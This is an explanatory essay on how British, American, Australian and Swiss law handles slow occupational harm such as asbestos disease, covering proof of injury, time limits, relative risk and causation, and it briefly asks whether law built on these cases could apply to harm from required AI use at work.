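# Slow workplace harm and the law: proving it, assigning it to an employer, and the duties to warn and protect, from asbestos to required AI use

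## How a claim for slow harm differs from a claim for an accident

Occupational disease is illness that a person's work causes or makes worse. Some of it appears within days, such as a rash from a solvent, but much of it builds up over years. Dust scars the lungs, noise wears away hearing, and vibrating tools damage the nerves and blood vessels of the hands. The worker may feel nothing for decades, and by the time of diagnosis may have had a dozen employers, some of which may have gone out of business. Courts and legislatures, especially in Britain and the United States, have spent decades taking rules that work well for accidents and adapting them to slow harm. Much of that work has concerned asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals once widely used in industry for insulation and fireproofing. Separate rules require employers to warn staff of hazards, measure exposure and supply protection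 before anyone falls ill.

A sick or injured worker can seek money through workers' compensation or a negligence claim. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays set benefits for injury or illness from work, whether or not the employer was at fault. In a negligence claim, the worker sues and must show that the employer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. In most of the United States, workers' compensation bars the worker from suing the employer (the exclusive remedy rule), but a British worker can draw the equivalent state benefit and still sue.

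### What the worker must prove

The worker must show that the employer owed a duty to take reasonable care for the worker's safety, that it breached this duty by doing less than a reasonable employer would have done at the time, that the worker suffered a kind of injury the courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury. The worker must also start the claim within the statutory time limit.

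The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities and American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A claimant who reaches 51% on every point wins in full, but gets nothing if any point reaches only 49%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court appeal over a death from asbestos, Lord Phillips acknowledged that under this rule some defendants will pay for harm they did not cause and others will escape liability for harm they did cause. He also quoted an earlier Scottish judge on the odd contrast between this standard and science. A court treats a probable link as proved, while a doctor who finds a link marginally probable treats it as a reason to start investigating.

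To prove causation, a claimant must ordinarily meet the but-for test by showing that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach. Showing that the breach made the harm more likely is not normally enough. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, noted that an attempt to extend liability on this weaker basis to all medical negligence cases had narrowly failed the year before.

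A warehouse worker breaks a hip when the rung of a ladder gives way. The employer's duty of care is not in doubt, since employers owe it to everyone they employ. To show breach, the worker can have the ladder examined and perhaps call a colleague who had reported the crack. An X-ray shows the injury, the limitation period runs from the date of the fall, and there is only one employer to sue. The UK Supreme Court has observed that most injury claims arise from accidents, and that the parties seldom dispute cause because a medical expert can describe exactly how the event did the damage.

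### Thirty years of dust

The Court of Appeal heard six asbestos appeals together in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2001), and its judgment began with the men's working lives. Edwin Matthews had 15 employers between 1962 and 1984 and breathed significant amounts of asbestos with three of them. One of the three was no longer worth suing. He spent only five or six weeks with another, a maker of asbestos pipes, but finished each day white with dust. He was diagnosed 27 years later, in 2000. Arthur Fairchild, a joiner, was exposed to asbestos while working for two firms that had long since stopped trading. Nobody could trace their insurers, so his widow sued the occupiers of two buildings where he had worked. Thomas Fox insulated pipes for up to two years in the 1950s and then worked at the Liverpool docks until 1989. When the House of Lords decided his case in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services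 Ltd and Others* (2002), there was still no evidence of when or how often he had handled asbestos cargoes, or of who employed him when he did.

The same requirements apply differently to histories like these. Duty is still simple in principle, though the company that owed it may no longer exist. Proving breach takes historical research, because a court judges an employer by what it ought to have known at the time. The House of Lords traced recognition of the danger back at least to a 1930 report on asbestos dust by Merewether and Price, and the trial judge in one of the six appeals held that Leeds City Council ought to have known of it from 1958. The injury also has no obvious date, because lungs may scar for years before the worker notices any loss of breath. A time limit that ran strictly from the exposure would usually expire before there was an illness to sue over.

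Matthews, Fox and Fairchild lost in the Court of Appeal in 2001 because no claimant could show whose asbestos dust had probably caused the disease. In each case a defendant had conceded that it breached a duty, and nobody disputed that asbestos was the cause. The House of Lords reversed the result the next year by relaxing the test of causation for such cases. The difficulty of proving which employer caused the disease remains wherever several have exposed a worker to the same hazard.

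Judges have since split causation into two questions, which the Court of Appeal called the "what" question and the "who" question in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016). James Heneghan, who had smoked, died of lung cancer in 2013. He had worked for six defendants one after another between 1961 and 1974, and for other employers before them. The "what" question was whether asbestos or something else, such as tobacco, had caused the cancer. Population statistics could answer it, because both sides accepted that asbestos had raised his risk more than fivefold. The "who" question was whose asbestos had caused the cancer, which medical science could not determine.

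An accident seldom raises either question. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide to science for American judges, describes three disciplines that a court may need when a claim involves disease from a toxic substance. Exposure scientists estimate how much of the substance entered the body. Toxicologists work out what a given dose does, mostly by studying animals and cells. Epidemiologists compare disease rates between groups of people, usually without any control over who was exposed to what.

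### The asbestos diseases

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2026), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, counted 126 workers killed in accidents at work in 2025/26, 31 of them by falls from a height. Its *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) put deaths from asbestos at around 5,000 a year, about forty times as many. The two figures reflect working conditions in different eras, because most people now dying of asbestos disease breathed in the dust before 1980. The time between first exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the illness is called latency.

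Four medical conditions matter for the law. The medical details below come largely from evidence that two chest physicians agreed on in the High Court case *Grieves & Ors v FT Everard & Sons* (2005), a test case involving ten men. The death figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

| Condition | What it is | Typical latency | Effect of a larger dose | Deaths in Great Britain, 2024 |
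|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural plaques | Patches of fibrous tissue on the lining around the lungs, normally without symptoms | Rarely visible within 20 years | Plaques are more common and more extensive | None from the plaques themselves |
| Asbestosis | Scarring of the lung tissue, which can disable and kill | Usually more than 20 years | Above a minimum dose, the disease is worse | 503 death certificates mention it |
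| Lung cancer | A tumour in the lung, with smoking as the commonest cause | At least 10 years, often decades | The disease is likelier, but no worse | Over 2,000 (estimate) |
| Mesothelioma | A cancer, usually of the lining around the lungs | About 40 years from first exposure to death | The disease is likelier, but no worse | 2,146 |

Pleural plaques do not turn into any of the other three conditions. They are evidence of past exposure, and the exposure creates the risk. Gordon Storey, one of the ten men, worked around asbestos as an apprentice draughtsman from 1957 to 1962. His chest X-rays were clear from 1974 until October 2000, when an X-ray for an unrelated cough showed plaques. The plaques caused him no symptoms, but a doctor put his chance of mesothelioma at 3%, and his chances of asbestosis and of lung cancer at 1% each.

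Asbestosis generally requires heavy exposure. Doctors can mistake it for other kinds of lung scarring, so the count of 503 may miss some cases. Lung cancers caused by asbestos are even harder to count because they usually look the same as those caused by tobacco, and exposure to both compounds the risk. HSE therefore estimates the national total from epidemiology, assuming roughly one asbestos lung cancer for every mesothelioma.

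Mesothelioma has the longest delay and the worst outlook, with death commonly following within 12 to 18 months of the first symptoms. According to the UK Supreme Court's 2011 summary, at least 30 years typically pass between exposure and the first malignant cell, and at least five more before a doctor can diagnose the disease. Asbestos that the worker breathes in during those last years does not contribute to the disease. An employer who wrongfully exposed the worker only at the end of a career may therefore have contributed nothing to the illness.

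### Dose, and whether it makes the disease worse

Cumulative dose is total exposure over time. For asbestos, the unit is the fibre-year, which is the number of fibres in a millilitre of air multiplied by the years a person breathed that air. Ten years at 2 fibres per millilitre make 20 fibre-years, and so do two years at 10. The parties in *Heneghan* agreed on a total of 133 fibre-years for the worker's whole working life. The six defendants together accounted for 46.9 fibre-years, or about 35% of the total, with individual shares of 2.5% to 10.1%. Another employer, whom nobody had sued, accounted for 56%.

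A divisible disease gets worse with each further dose. Examples are asbestosis, silicosis (lung scarring from silica dust), industrial deafness and vibration white finger. Suppose three employers supplied 50%, 30% and 20% of the dust behind a case of asbestosis. Each made the worker's lungs worse by roughly its share, so a court can hold each liable for that share of the damages, though the UK Supreme Court conceded that the division may be "rough and ready".

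A higher dose makes an indivisible disease, such as lung cancer or mesothelioma, more likely but not more severe. The doctors in *Heneghan* agreed that once a lung cancer has developed, the amount of asbestos or smoke that led to it does not affect the symptoms or the outcome. In the example of the three employers, the one responsible for 20% of the dust therefore cannot be said to have caused a fifth of the cancer. Its fibres may have started the disease or played no part in it. The trial judge accepted that even the smallest share of Heneghan's dose, 2.5%, meant millions of fibres capable of starting a fatal process, but he wrote, in a passage the Court of Appeal quoted, that whether they had done so "remains an open question".

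The distinction depends on the disease, so one worker's exposure to the same dust can lead to both kinds of claim. If the worker has asbestosis, a court can calculate each employer's share of the claim. If mesothelioma follows, the exposure records may be identical, but they now show only how much each employer added to the risk.

### Why asbestos is the reference case

Asbestos disease is among the best documented slow harms at work. Scientists can measure asbestos in the air and in lung tissue, and they know which diseases it causes, though the exact mechanism of mesothelioma is still uncertain. Mesothelioma is also close to being a signature disease, meaning one so rare without a particular exposure that the diagnosis indicates the cause. In 2001 the Court of Appeal put the number of British cases each year at 1,500 among people with a known history of asbestos exposure and 50 or 60 among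 people without one.

*Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual*, a commentary on the American guide by the lawyer Schachtman, calls this view of mesothelioma discredited. The view is certainly too simple. The UK Supreme Court noted that a significant proportion of patients have no record of exposure at work, though it thought asbestos in the general environment was the likely source for them. For British claims, a looser version is mostly enough. If asbestos causes nearly all cases, the diagnosis comes close to settling what caused the disease.

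HSE estimates that asbestos causes more than 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year, but the state's industrial injuries benefit scheme recorded 85 new cases of asbestos lung cancer in 2024. HSE warns that such counts fall far short of the true number. Most people whose lung cancer comes from asbestos are probably never recorded as asbestos victims, and people who don't know that work caused their illness are unlikely to sue.

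Courts have also dealt with many asbestos claims. The Court of Appeal said the work histories in *Fairchild* had already recurred "many, many times in asbestos litigation all over the world". Britain's highest court returned to the problem of cause in 2002, 2006 and 2011, and Parliament legislated in 2006. These cases have tested everything a claimant must prove.

Some employers now require staff to use AI tools, either by instructing them to or by setting targets for use. Whether this harms anyone is a matter of evidence. If it does so gradually, how much of the law developed for asbestos claims could a worker use to prove it?

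## When gradual damage counts as an injury, and when the time to sue runs out

Before a court considers who caused a worker's harm, it has to decide whether that harm counts as an injury in law. A broken hip clearly counts, but dust and chemicals can change a person's body years before the person feels anything, and some of these changes never lead to illness. Judges have had to decide which of these changes a worker can sue over. Their answer also affects the time limit for suing, because a limit that runs from the date of injury can expire while the worker still feels well.

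### Symptomless changes to the body

In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co Ltd* (2007), the House of Lords ruled unanimously that pleural plaques were not damage. The English litigation had begun with ten test cases in the High Court. *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*, an article in the trade journal Insurance Law Monthly, described the ruling as reversing 20 years of settled practice. The British Asbestos Newsletter (2007) estimated that sufferers would lose up to £25 million a year.

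Lord Hoffmann defined damage as being physically or economically worse off, as the UK Supreme Court recalled in *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018). The plaques did not make the men worse off, because they were harmless in themselves. The men's risk of mesothelioma and their anxiety came from the exposure, not the plaques. The men could not add the plaques, risk and anxiety together to make an injury, because each counted for nothing on its own, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, its note on the same appeals.

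One claimant became clinically depressed after learning of his plaques. Psychiatric illness can count as damage, but he lost too, because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would fall ill from such news. The Scottish Parliament restored plaques claims with the Damages (Asbestos-related Conditions) (Scotland) Act 2009, but *Rothwell* remains the law in England.

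The three claimants in *Dryden* worked in Johnson Matthey's catalytic converter factories. The company failed to clean the factories properly, and the men became sensitised to platinum salts. Their immune systems had produced an antibody that would probably cause an allergy if they were exposed again, with symptoms such as running eyes, irritated skin and bronchial problems. They would have no symptoms if they avoided the salts. When routine skin tests revealed the antibody, the company barred the men from any area where they might be exposed. Two lost their jobs, and the third moved to a role that he said paid much less. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal saw this as a loss of income without an injury, for which the law of negligence ordinarily gives no damages, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

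Read together, the two cases mean that a physical change counts as an injury if it has left the person appreciably worse off in health or bodily capability. The effect must be more than negligible, but the person need not feel it. The court relied for this last point on *Cartledge v E Jopling & Sons Ltd* (1963), a House of Lords case about steel dressers whose lungs were scarred by silica dust.

| Bodily change | Symptoms in ordinary life | Effect on the person | Injury? |
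|---|---|---|---|
| Silica scars on the lungs (*Cartledge*) | None | Less lung capacity under unusual exertion, more vulnerability to bronchitis and tuberculosis, a shorter life expectancy | Yes |
| Pleural plaques (*Rothwell*) | None | None | No |
| Platinum sensitisation (*Dryden*) | None away from the salts | Can no longer safely work near platinum salts | Yes |

Johnson Matthey argued that the men were seeking compensation for an allergy they would never develop, since they no longer worked near the salts. It also blamed their lost work on its safety agreement with their union, which required it to move sensitised staff. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, answered that sensitised people would have to avoid the salts whoever employed them, even without such an agreement.

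The company's barrister conceded that a worker who became sensitive to sunlight would have an injury, but argued that platinum salts were different because people do not encounter them in everyday life. Lady Black replied that for these men, everyday life had meant jobs that exposed them to the salts. She compared them to a coffee taster whose sense of taste declines by an amount that people in other jobs would not notice.

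A person's job is therefore relevant to whether a bodily change is harmful. Lady Black thought that a sensitised worker about to retire would still have an injury, but would probably receive smaller damages. This reasoning depended on the antibody, and the court did not decide whether the men could have claimed for lost earnings alone, a claim both lower courts had rejected.

### Risk and fear without illness

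The leading American rulings on workers who have breathed asbestos but are still healthy come from railway cases. The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 lets railway workers sue their employers for negligence, which most other American workers cannot do.

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a New York railway, worked around asbestos for about an hour each working day between 1985 and 1988, and was often covered in dust from stripping insulation off pipes. His experts put his added risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1% to 5%, though regular checkups had found nothing wrong. He sued for his distress and the cost of future checkups. The railway admitted negligence, but the US Supreme Court rejected both claims in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997).

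The court held that a worker in Buckley's position could not recover damages for distress until he had symptoms of a disease. Justice Breyer doubted that a jury could tell whether a strong reaction to a small rise in risk was genuine. He also cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and worried that paying many frightened people might leave less money for those who later became ill.

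Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years of checkups, or $34,200. By comparison, a group representing asbestos manufacturers had been settling claims from people already injured by asbestos for an average of about $12,500. Federal rules also required employers to provide medical monitoring for workers exposed to asbestos, so a lump sum might have paid for tests Buckley would get anyway.

The Supreme Court rejected only an unrestricted lump sum for checkups and left open whether a railway worker could have something more limited. Courts in New Jersey and Utah had allowed healthy people to claim the cost of monitoring, but had suggested safeguards such as a court-supervised fund. Buckley argued that it was unfair to make the exposed worker pay instead of the negligent employer, and that early tests might catch a disease while doctors could still treat it. The majority accepted that these arguments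 had weight. Two justices dissented from the ruling on checkups.

Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that six former railway employees with asbestosis, who said they were afraid of getting cancer, could recover for that fear as part of their pain and suffering. The majority pointed to old cases in which people bitten by dogs had recovered for fear of rabies as well as for the wound. Experts on both sides had put the chance that a person with asbestosis would die of mesothelioma at about one in ten.

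The railway objected that asbestosis does not itself cause cancer, so the fear of cancer was unrelated to the injury. The men with plaques lost to a very similar argument in *Rothwell*, but it failed in *Ayers* because the American rule is wider. Under that rule, anyone who suffers bodily harm through a defendant's negligence can recover for distress caused by either the harm or the negligent conduct. A man with mild asbestosis may therefore receive damages for fearing mesothelioma, while Buckley, whose fear also came from asbestos dust, receives nothing.

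That difference is hard to defend on medical grounds, but the court had a practical reason for it. Few people who breathe asbestos develop asbestosis, so requiring a disease keeps the number of claims manageable. The worker must also prove that the fear is "genuine and serious". In 2009 the court overturned a $5 million award to a railway electrician because the jury had not heard about that requirement, as Courthouse News reported in *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker*.

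### From exposure to discovery

In *Cartledge*, the steel dressers argued that a man who does not know of his disease has not yet suffered any damage. The Lords held that the men's scars were already an injury, even though nobody could feel them, so the time limit had started when the scars formed and had since expired. Parliament has since changed the rule. Under the Limitation Act 1980, an English claimant ordinarily has three years from the injury or, if later, from the date they knew or should have known of it and its likely cause.

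A time limit that started at exposure would be even harsher, and the worker could not avoid it by suing early, because a negligence claim requires damage.

Tom Urie's case shows why it is hard to date a gradual injury. He worked for about thirty years as a fireman on steam locomotives, which dropped sand on the rails to improve their grip. He said that the sand was 80% to 90% silica and that badly adjusted equipment filled the cabs with dust. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and doctors diagnosed silicosis within weeks. He sued in November 1941, under a statute that allowed three years to sue.

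In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the US Supreme Court held that a worker like Urie is injured only when the accumulated effects of the dust appear. The court rejected the railway trustee's argument that Urie had sued too late because, after so much dust, he must have had silicosis before November 1938. Justice Rutledge wrote that this approach would give Urie only a "delusive remedy", since it assumed that he knew of a moment in the disease that nobody could identify even afterwards. The court also rejected a reading that treated every breath of dust as a separate wrong, which would have limited Urie to the harm from his last eighteen months at work.

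Courts and legislatures developed this idea into the discovery rule, under which the time limit starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. In *Young v. Clinchfield Railroad Company* (available on OpenJurist), a later silicosis case, a federal court applied *Urie* and called a limit that ran from the wrongful act "totally inapplicable" to such a disease. But as late as 1981, New York's highest court still counted the time limit from when the asbestos entered the body.

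### One worker, two diseases

A worker may discover a mild illness first and a fatal one years later. Henry Wilson became an insulation worker in the Washington area in 1941. In February 1973 an X-ray showed mild asbestosis. He claimed workers' compensation and took a job with little or no asbestos, but did not sue anyone. In February 1978 doctors found mesothelioma, and he died that May at 56. His widow, Blannie Wilson, sued the makers and distributors of the asbestos products in May 1979.

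The defendants replied that Wilson had only one claim, covering every present and future harm from the same exposure. They argued that the three-year limit started with the asbestosis diagnosis in 1973 and ran out in 1976, two years before anyone knew of the cancer. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982), in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later wrote the *Ayers* judgment. The court held that the time limit for a separate disease does not start until that disease appears.

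Ginsburg's most persuasive reason came from the rules on damages. American courts traditionally compensate a future illness only if the claimant shows that it is more likely than not to occur. On the figures in *Ayers*, a person with asbestosis has about a one in ten chance of dying of mesothelioma, far below that standard. If Wilson had sued over the risk of cancer in 1973, the defendants would have called the claim speculative. When his widow sued over the cancer itself, they argued that she was too late. Under their rule, nobody in his position could recover for cancer unless it appeared during a lawsuit over the asbestosis. Ginsburg added that such a rule would push people with mild illnesses to sue as a precaution, even if they did not yet need the money.

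Virginia's highest court sided with the defendants in this argument three decades later. Orvin Kiser worked at a DuPont plant from 1957 to 1985. He learned in 1988 that he had asbestosis and sued asbestos companies in 1990. Doctors diagnosed mesothelioma in November 2008, he died the following March, and in October 2010 his widow sued 21 companies that had not been part of the first case. The Supreme Court of Virginia ruled in *Kiser v. A.W. Chesterton Co.* (2013) that the two-year limit on her claim had started with the asbestosis diagnosis and had therefore expired in 1990, some 18 years before his mesothelioma was diagnosed.

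The decision depended on the wording of a Virginia statute, which starts the time limit when a doctor first tells the patient of "asbestosis, interstitial fibrosis, mesothelioma, or other disabling asbestos-related injury or disease". Phyllis Kiser argued that listing the diseases separately gave each its own claim. The majority read the list to mean that a diagnosis of any of them would start the time limit for a single claim. They said one wrongful act against one person's bodily safety creates one claim, however many illnesses follow. They acknowledged the "quandary" this created for workers and left it to the legislature. Two dissenting judges replied that asbestosis and mesothelioma were distinct harms that arose at different times. They said courts had made the rules on when a claim comes into existence and could refine them.

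Under Virginia's rule, Henry Wilson's time to sue would have ended in February 1975, three years before doctors found his cancer. Orvin Kiser's time would have started in November 2008 under the D.C. Circuit's rule, and his widow would have sued with a year left. But Kiser had already sued over his asbestosis, and the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a worker who had taken such a claim to judgment could sue again over cancer. In *Ayers*, the Supreme Court noted that most American courts follow the separate-disease rule, which it described as allowing one recovery after another as long as nobody is paid twice for the same harm.

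English courts can reach a similar result through provisional damages. A worker with asbestosis accepts compensation for that illness and may claim more if they later develop a disease the court specified, such as mesothelioma.

### Final deadlines

Under a discovery rule, a company may face new claims for as long as its former workers are alive. Some legislatures have therefore added a final deadline that runs from the exposure or another fixed event, even if the illness has not yet appeared. American lawyers call this a statute of repose, and the Swiss equivalent is an absolute limitation period.

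Defendants have good reasons for wanting a time limit on claims. After forty years the foreman may be dead and the company may have thrown away its records, so an employer that took proper precautions in 1965 may be unable to prove it. Companies also find it hard to plan without knowing how many old claims are still to come. An insurer that covered a factory in the 1960s cannot close its books on those policies while workers may still fall ill. The British Asbestos Newsletter put the total value of the plaques claims that ended with *Rothwell* at £1.4 billion.

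In *Wilson*, Ginsburg accepted that a defendant's interest in certainty favoured an early cut-off, but she thought the evidence favoured a later one, because proof of a slow disease, its cause and its effects tends to accumulate with time. This is true of medical evidence but much less so of evidence about the workplace. In Thomas Fox's case, waiting would not have shown who employed him at the docks. But missing records often harm the worker at least as much as the employer, because the worker has to prove breach and causation.

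In *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the limits on final deadlines for suing. Hans Moor, a Swiss fitter, worked with asbestos from 1965 to 1978. Doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma in 2004, and he died in 2005, aged 58. According to the Council of Europe's summary, he sued his former employer just before his death, and his widow and children continued the case. The Swiss courts applied a ten-year limit that ran from the exposure, so his time to sue had run out by 1988, 16 years before his diagnosis.

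The European Court of Human Rights found in *Affaire Howald Moor et autres c. Suisse* (2014) that Switzerland had breached a family's right of access to a court. According to the UCALL Blog (2014), a Dutch academic law site, the judges held that courts calculating the time limit for suing should take into account any long period when the victim could not have known of the disease.

The Swiss Federal Court read the Moor judgment narrowly. In the 1960s and 1970s, Marcel Jann lived next to an asbestos plant in a house he rented from the plant's owner, Eternit. He died of cancer of the lining of the lung in 2006, and his family sued in 2009. The Federal Court held that they were too late. In a passage reproduced in Letselschade Magazine, a Dutch personal injury journal, the court said that nothing in the Moor judgment ruled out absolute time limits in general or required it to accept a claim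 brought 37 years after the alleged damage.

The family then won at the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024) that the Swiss method of fixing the start date had impaired the very essence of their right to a court. The court's objection concerned the exceptional position of asbestos victims, and it did not forbid final deadlines in general. Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling* reports that the Federal Court later agreed to reopen the case and sent it back to the high court in the canton of Glarus.

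Switzerland has since lengthened its absolute time limit from ten years to 20, according to The Swiss Times' *Asbestos victims* (2024). Hans Moor was last exposed in 1978, so even the longer period would have ended in 1998, six years before his diagnosis.

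## Proving how large the exposure was and that it caused the disease

A worker with a recognised injury who has sued in time still has to prove what caused it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), then a draft of an influential summary of American injury law, distinguishes general from specific causation. General causation means that a substance can cause the disease, and specific causation means that it did so in this particular person.

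Evidence of general causation usually comes from epidemiology. A higher rate of disease among exposed workers may be due to chance, or to another difference between them and unexposed workers, such as heavier smoking. Epidemiologists weigh these possibilities using a list of considerations known as the Hill guidelines. The Institute stresses in its draft that this takes judgment, and that reasonable scientists can disagree about the same studies. The question was settled long ago for asbestos and lung cancer. Nobody can carry out a valid study of a newer hazard with a long latency until people have begun to fall ill, so the earliest claimants may have to sue before the research exists. Most American courts therefore do not require epidemiology in every case.

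Specific causation, meaning that the exposure caused a particular worker's disease, is harder to prove because a study of a group does not show which of its members fell ill from the exposure. For a signature disease, which rarely has any other cause, the diagnosis is nearly enough proof. But lung cancer has several common causes, so courts have had to rely on probabilities.

### The probability of causation

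Suppose 10,000 men who never worked with asbestos develop 100 lung cancers over some period, while 10,000 otherwise similar men who did work with it develop 260. The relative risk, the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, is 2.6. About 100 of the 260 cancers would have happened anyway, and asbestos accounts for the other 160. Nobody can tell which cancers asbestos caused, but the chance that it caused any given one of the 260 is 160 out of 260, or about 62%.

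The same reasoning works for any relative risk (RR). If the unexposed group's rate is 1, the exposed group's rate is RR and the excess is RR − 1. The excess as a share of all the exposed group's cases is:

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of exactly 2, the excess cases equal the background cases, so the probability that the exposure caused the claimant's disease is 50% and the claimant narrowly loses. Above 2, the exposure is more likely than not to be the cause.

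To use the formula, a court needs to know how much the worker's own dose raised the risk. The Helsinki criteria, which international experts agreed in 1997 for linking diseases to asbestos, put the added risk of lung cancer at 0.5% to 4% for each fibre-year. At 4%, the relative risk is 1 plus 0.04 times the number of fibre-years.

| Cumulative dose | Relative risk | Probability that asbestos caused the cancer |
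|---|---|---|
| 10 fibre-years | 1.4 | 29% |
| 25 fibre-years | 2.0 | 50% |
| 40 fibre-years | 2.6 | 62% |
| 133 fibre-years (the agreed total in *Heneghan*) | 6.3 | 84% |

The threshold for receiving full damages rather than none is 25 fibre-years, but it depends heavily on the estimate of added risk per fibre-year. If each fibre-year adds 0.5%, a worker with 40 fibre-years has a relative risk of only 1.2, and the probability that the exposure caused the disease is 17%.

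The formula gives an average for the people in the study, and a claimant may differ from them. The American Law Institute lists dose, age, sex, general health and contact with other causes of the disease as relevant differences. Ruling out another cause can considerably raise the probability that the exposure caused the claimant's disease. With a relative risk of 1.4, an exposed group has 140 cases for every 100 in the unexposed group, and the exposure accounts for 40 of them, or 29%. If a separate, independent cause explains 70 of the other 100, and the claimant never came into contact with it, only 70 cases like the claimant's remain. The exposure caused 40 of those, so the probability rises to 57%.

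### Doubling as a legal test

Kelly Havner was born without fingers or a thumb on her right hand. Her parents blamed Bendectin, a drug her mother had taken for morning sickness, and a jury agreed (Texas Court of Appeals, 1995). In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the evidence of causation was legally insufficient.

In *Havner*, the Texas Supreme Court tied the more-likely-than-not standard to a doubling of the risk. A claimant who relied on epidemiology needed studies showing that the drug more than doubled the risk, and also had to resemble the people in those studies and address other plausible causes. The court said that a relative risk above 2 was not a litmus test. It applied the same requirements in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), rejecting a family's claim that the painkiller Vioxx had caused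 a death, and later extended the doubling requirement to mesothelioma in *Bostic*.

American courts generally accept a relative risk above 2 as enough for a jury to consider specific causation. Texas goes further and requires it for claims that rest on epidemiology. The American Law Institute advised courts to be cautious about turning scientific principles into fixed legal thresholds, partly because deciding how much evidence is enough is a legal judgment.

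English judges have been wary of relying on statistics alone. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Rodger endorsed a textbook's view that, unless a special rule applies, a court needs some non-statistical evidence before it infers cause from an association. The usual example is a town where most of the taxis are blue. If a taxi of unknown colour knocks someone down, the proportion of blue taxis does little to show what happened in that accident. But Lord Rodger also said that epidemiology could form an important part of the proof.

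### A smoker with a small asbestos dose

Paul Cotton smoked 15 to 20 cigarettes a day for about 26 years and died of lung cancer in 2002. He had worked with asbestos cement pipes for a South Australian government department from 1975 to 1978, and came into contact with asbestos again at a chemicals company from 1990. His estate sued both employers and the maker of the pipes. It won at trial and in the Western Australian Court of Appeal, but the High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against it in *Amaca Pty Ltd v Ellis* (2010).

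Four experts put the relative risk from Cotton's asbestos exposure at between 1.1 and 1.3, and the relative risk from his smoking at between 7.7 and 20. They agreed that smoking and asbestos together produce more lung cancers than the sum of their separate effects. Professor de Klerk, an epidemiologist, gave the figures most favourable to the estate, 1.3 for asbestos and 7.7 for smoking. If the two risks multiply, a man like Cotton had about ten times the background risk, and the shares of that risk from each source match the probabilities de Klerk gave the court.

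| Explanation for the cancer | Share of the total risk | De Klerk's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos | 1.0 | 10% |
| Smoking alone | 6.7 | 67% |
| Asbestos alone | 0.3 | 3% |
| Smoking and asbestos together | 2.0 | 20% |

Asbestos played a part in the last two rows, which add up to 23%. The formula gives the same answer for a relative risk of 1.3. No expert gave a higher figure.

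The estate argued that smoking and asbestos must have acted together to cause Cotton's cancer, because each multiplies the other's effect. The judges replied that this combined effect implied only that the two had acted together in some smokers' cancers. Showing that asbestos might have contributed to Cotton's cancer was not enough, because the estate had to show that it probably had.

The judges emphasised that smoking was a far likelier cause than asbestos. But on this evidence, the probability that asbestos contributed to Cotton's cancer was only 23% because his asbestos dose had raised his risk by so little, not because he smoked. When two risks multiply, the relative risk from asbestos is the same for smokers and non-smokers. For a man who smoked as Cotton did but had a relative risk of 2.6 from asbestos, the chance that asbestos contributed would be 62%, even though smoking would still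 be the likelier contributor.

The estate also pointed out that, on this reasoning, everyone in Cotton's position would lose, even though asbestos had certainly contributed to some of their cancers. De Klerk's figures would put that share at 23 in every 100. The High Court accepted this result and attributed it to the limits of knowledge about what causes cancer. The estate had not argued that an increase in risk was enough by itself, so the judges did not consider whether Australia should follow the English asbestos cases. Workers with lung cancer can still win in Australia. Mondaq's *Each period of exposure to asbestos held to have made a contribution* describes a later case in which an appeal court found for the worker and distinguished *Ellis* because the evidence in that case had pointed to smoking.

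### Cancers that come early

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the formula can understate the probability of causation. It counts only the extra cases in the exposed group, so it leaves out people who would have developed the disease anyway but developed it sooner because of the exposure.

Suppose 100 men would all have developed lung cancer at 70, but asbestos brings the disease forward to 60. A study that counts cancers up to the age of 75 will find 100 cases with asbestos and 100 without it. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, yet every man has lost ten healthy years. The formula therefore gives a minimum probability, provided that the exposure does not also prevent some cancers. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, the 2011 chapter by Green, Freedman and Gordis in the American judges' guide, similarly treated earlier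 onset as a situation in which a doubling of risk does not give a reliable probability.

Schachtman, the lawyer who criticised the guide's treatment of signature diseases, disputed this on his blog, Tortini. He argued in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) that researchers can calculate relative risks for particular periods after first exposure. That method works for the 100 men, because a count of cancers between ages 55 and 65 would find every case in the exposed group and none in the unexposed group. It works less well if cancers occur at a steady rate over many years and asbestos makes each one occur five years earlier. After the first few years, both groups would have the same number of new cases in any period, and the relative risk would again be 1.

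Schachtman's other reply, in an undated post on Tortini, was that the burden of proof stays with the claimant. If there is serious evidence that the risk falls mainly in one period or on one group, researchers can study that period or group. This is a good answer to a claimant who offers only the possibility that the true figure is higher. But a relative risk below 2 means only that the statistics have not proved the claim by themselves, and is not evidence that the exposure was harmless.

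### Reconstructing a dose from one man's memory

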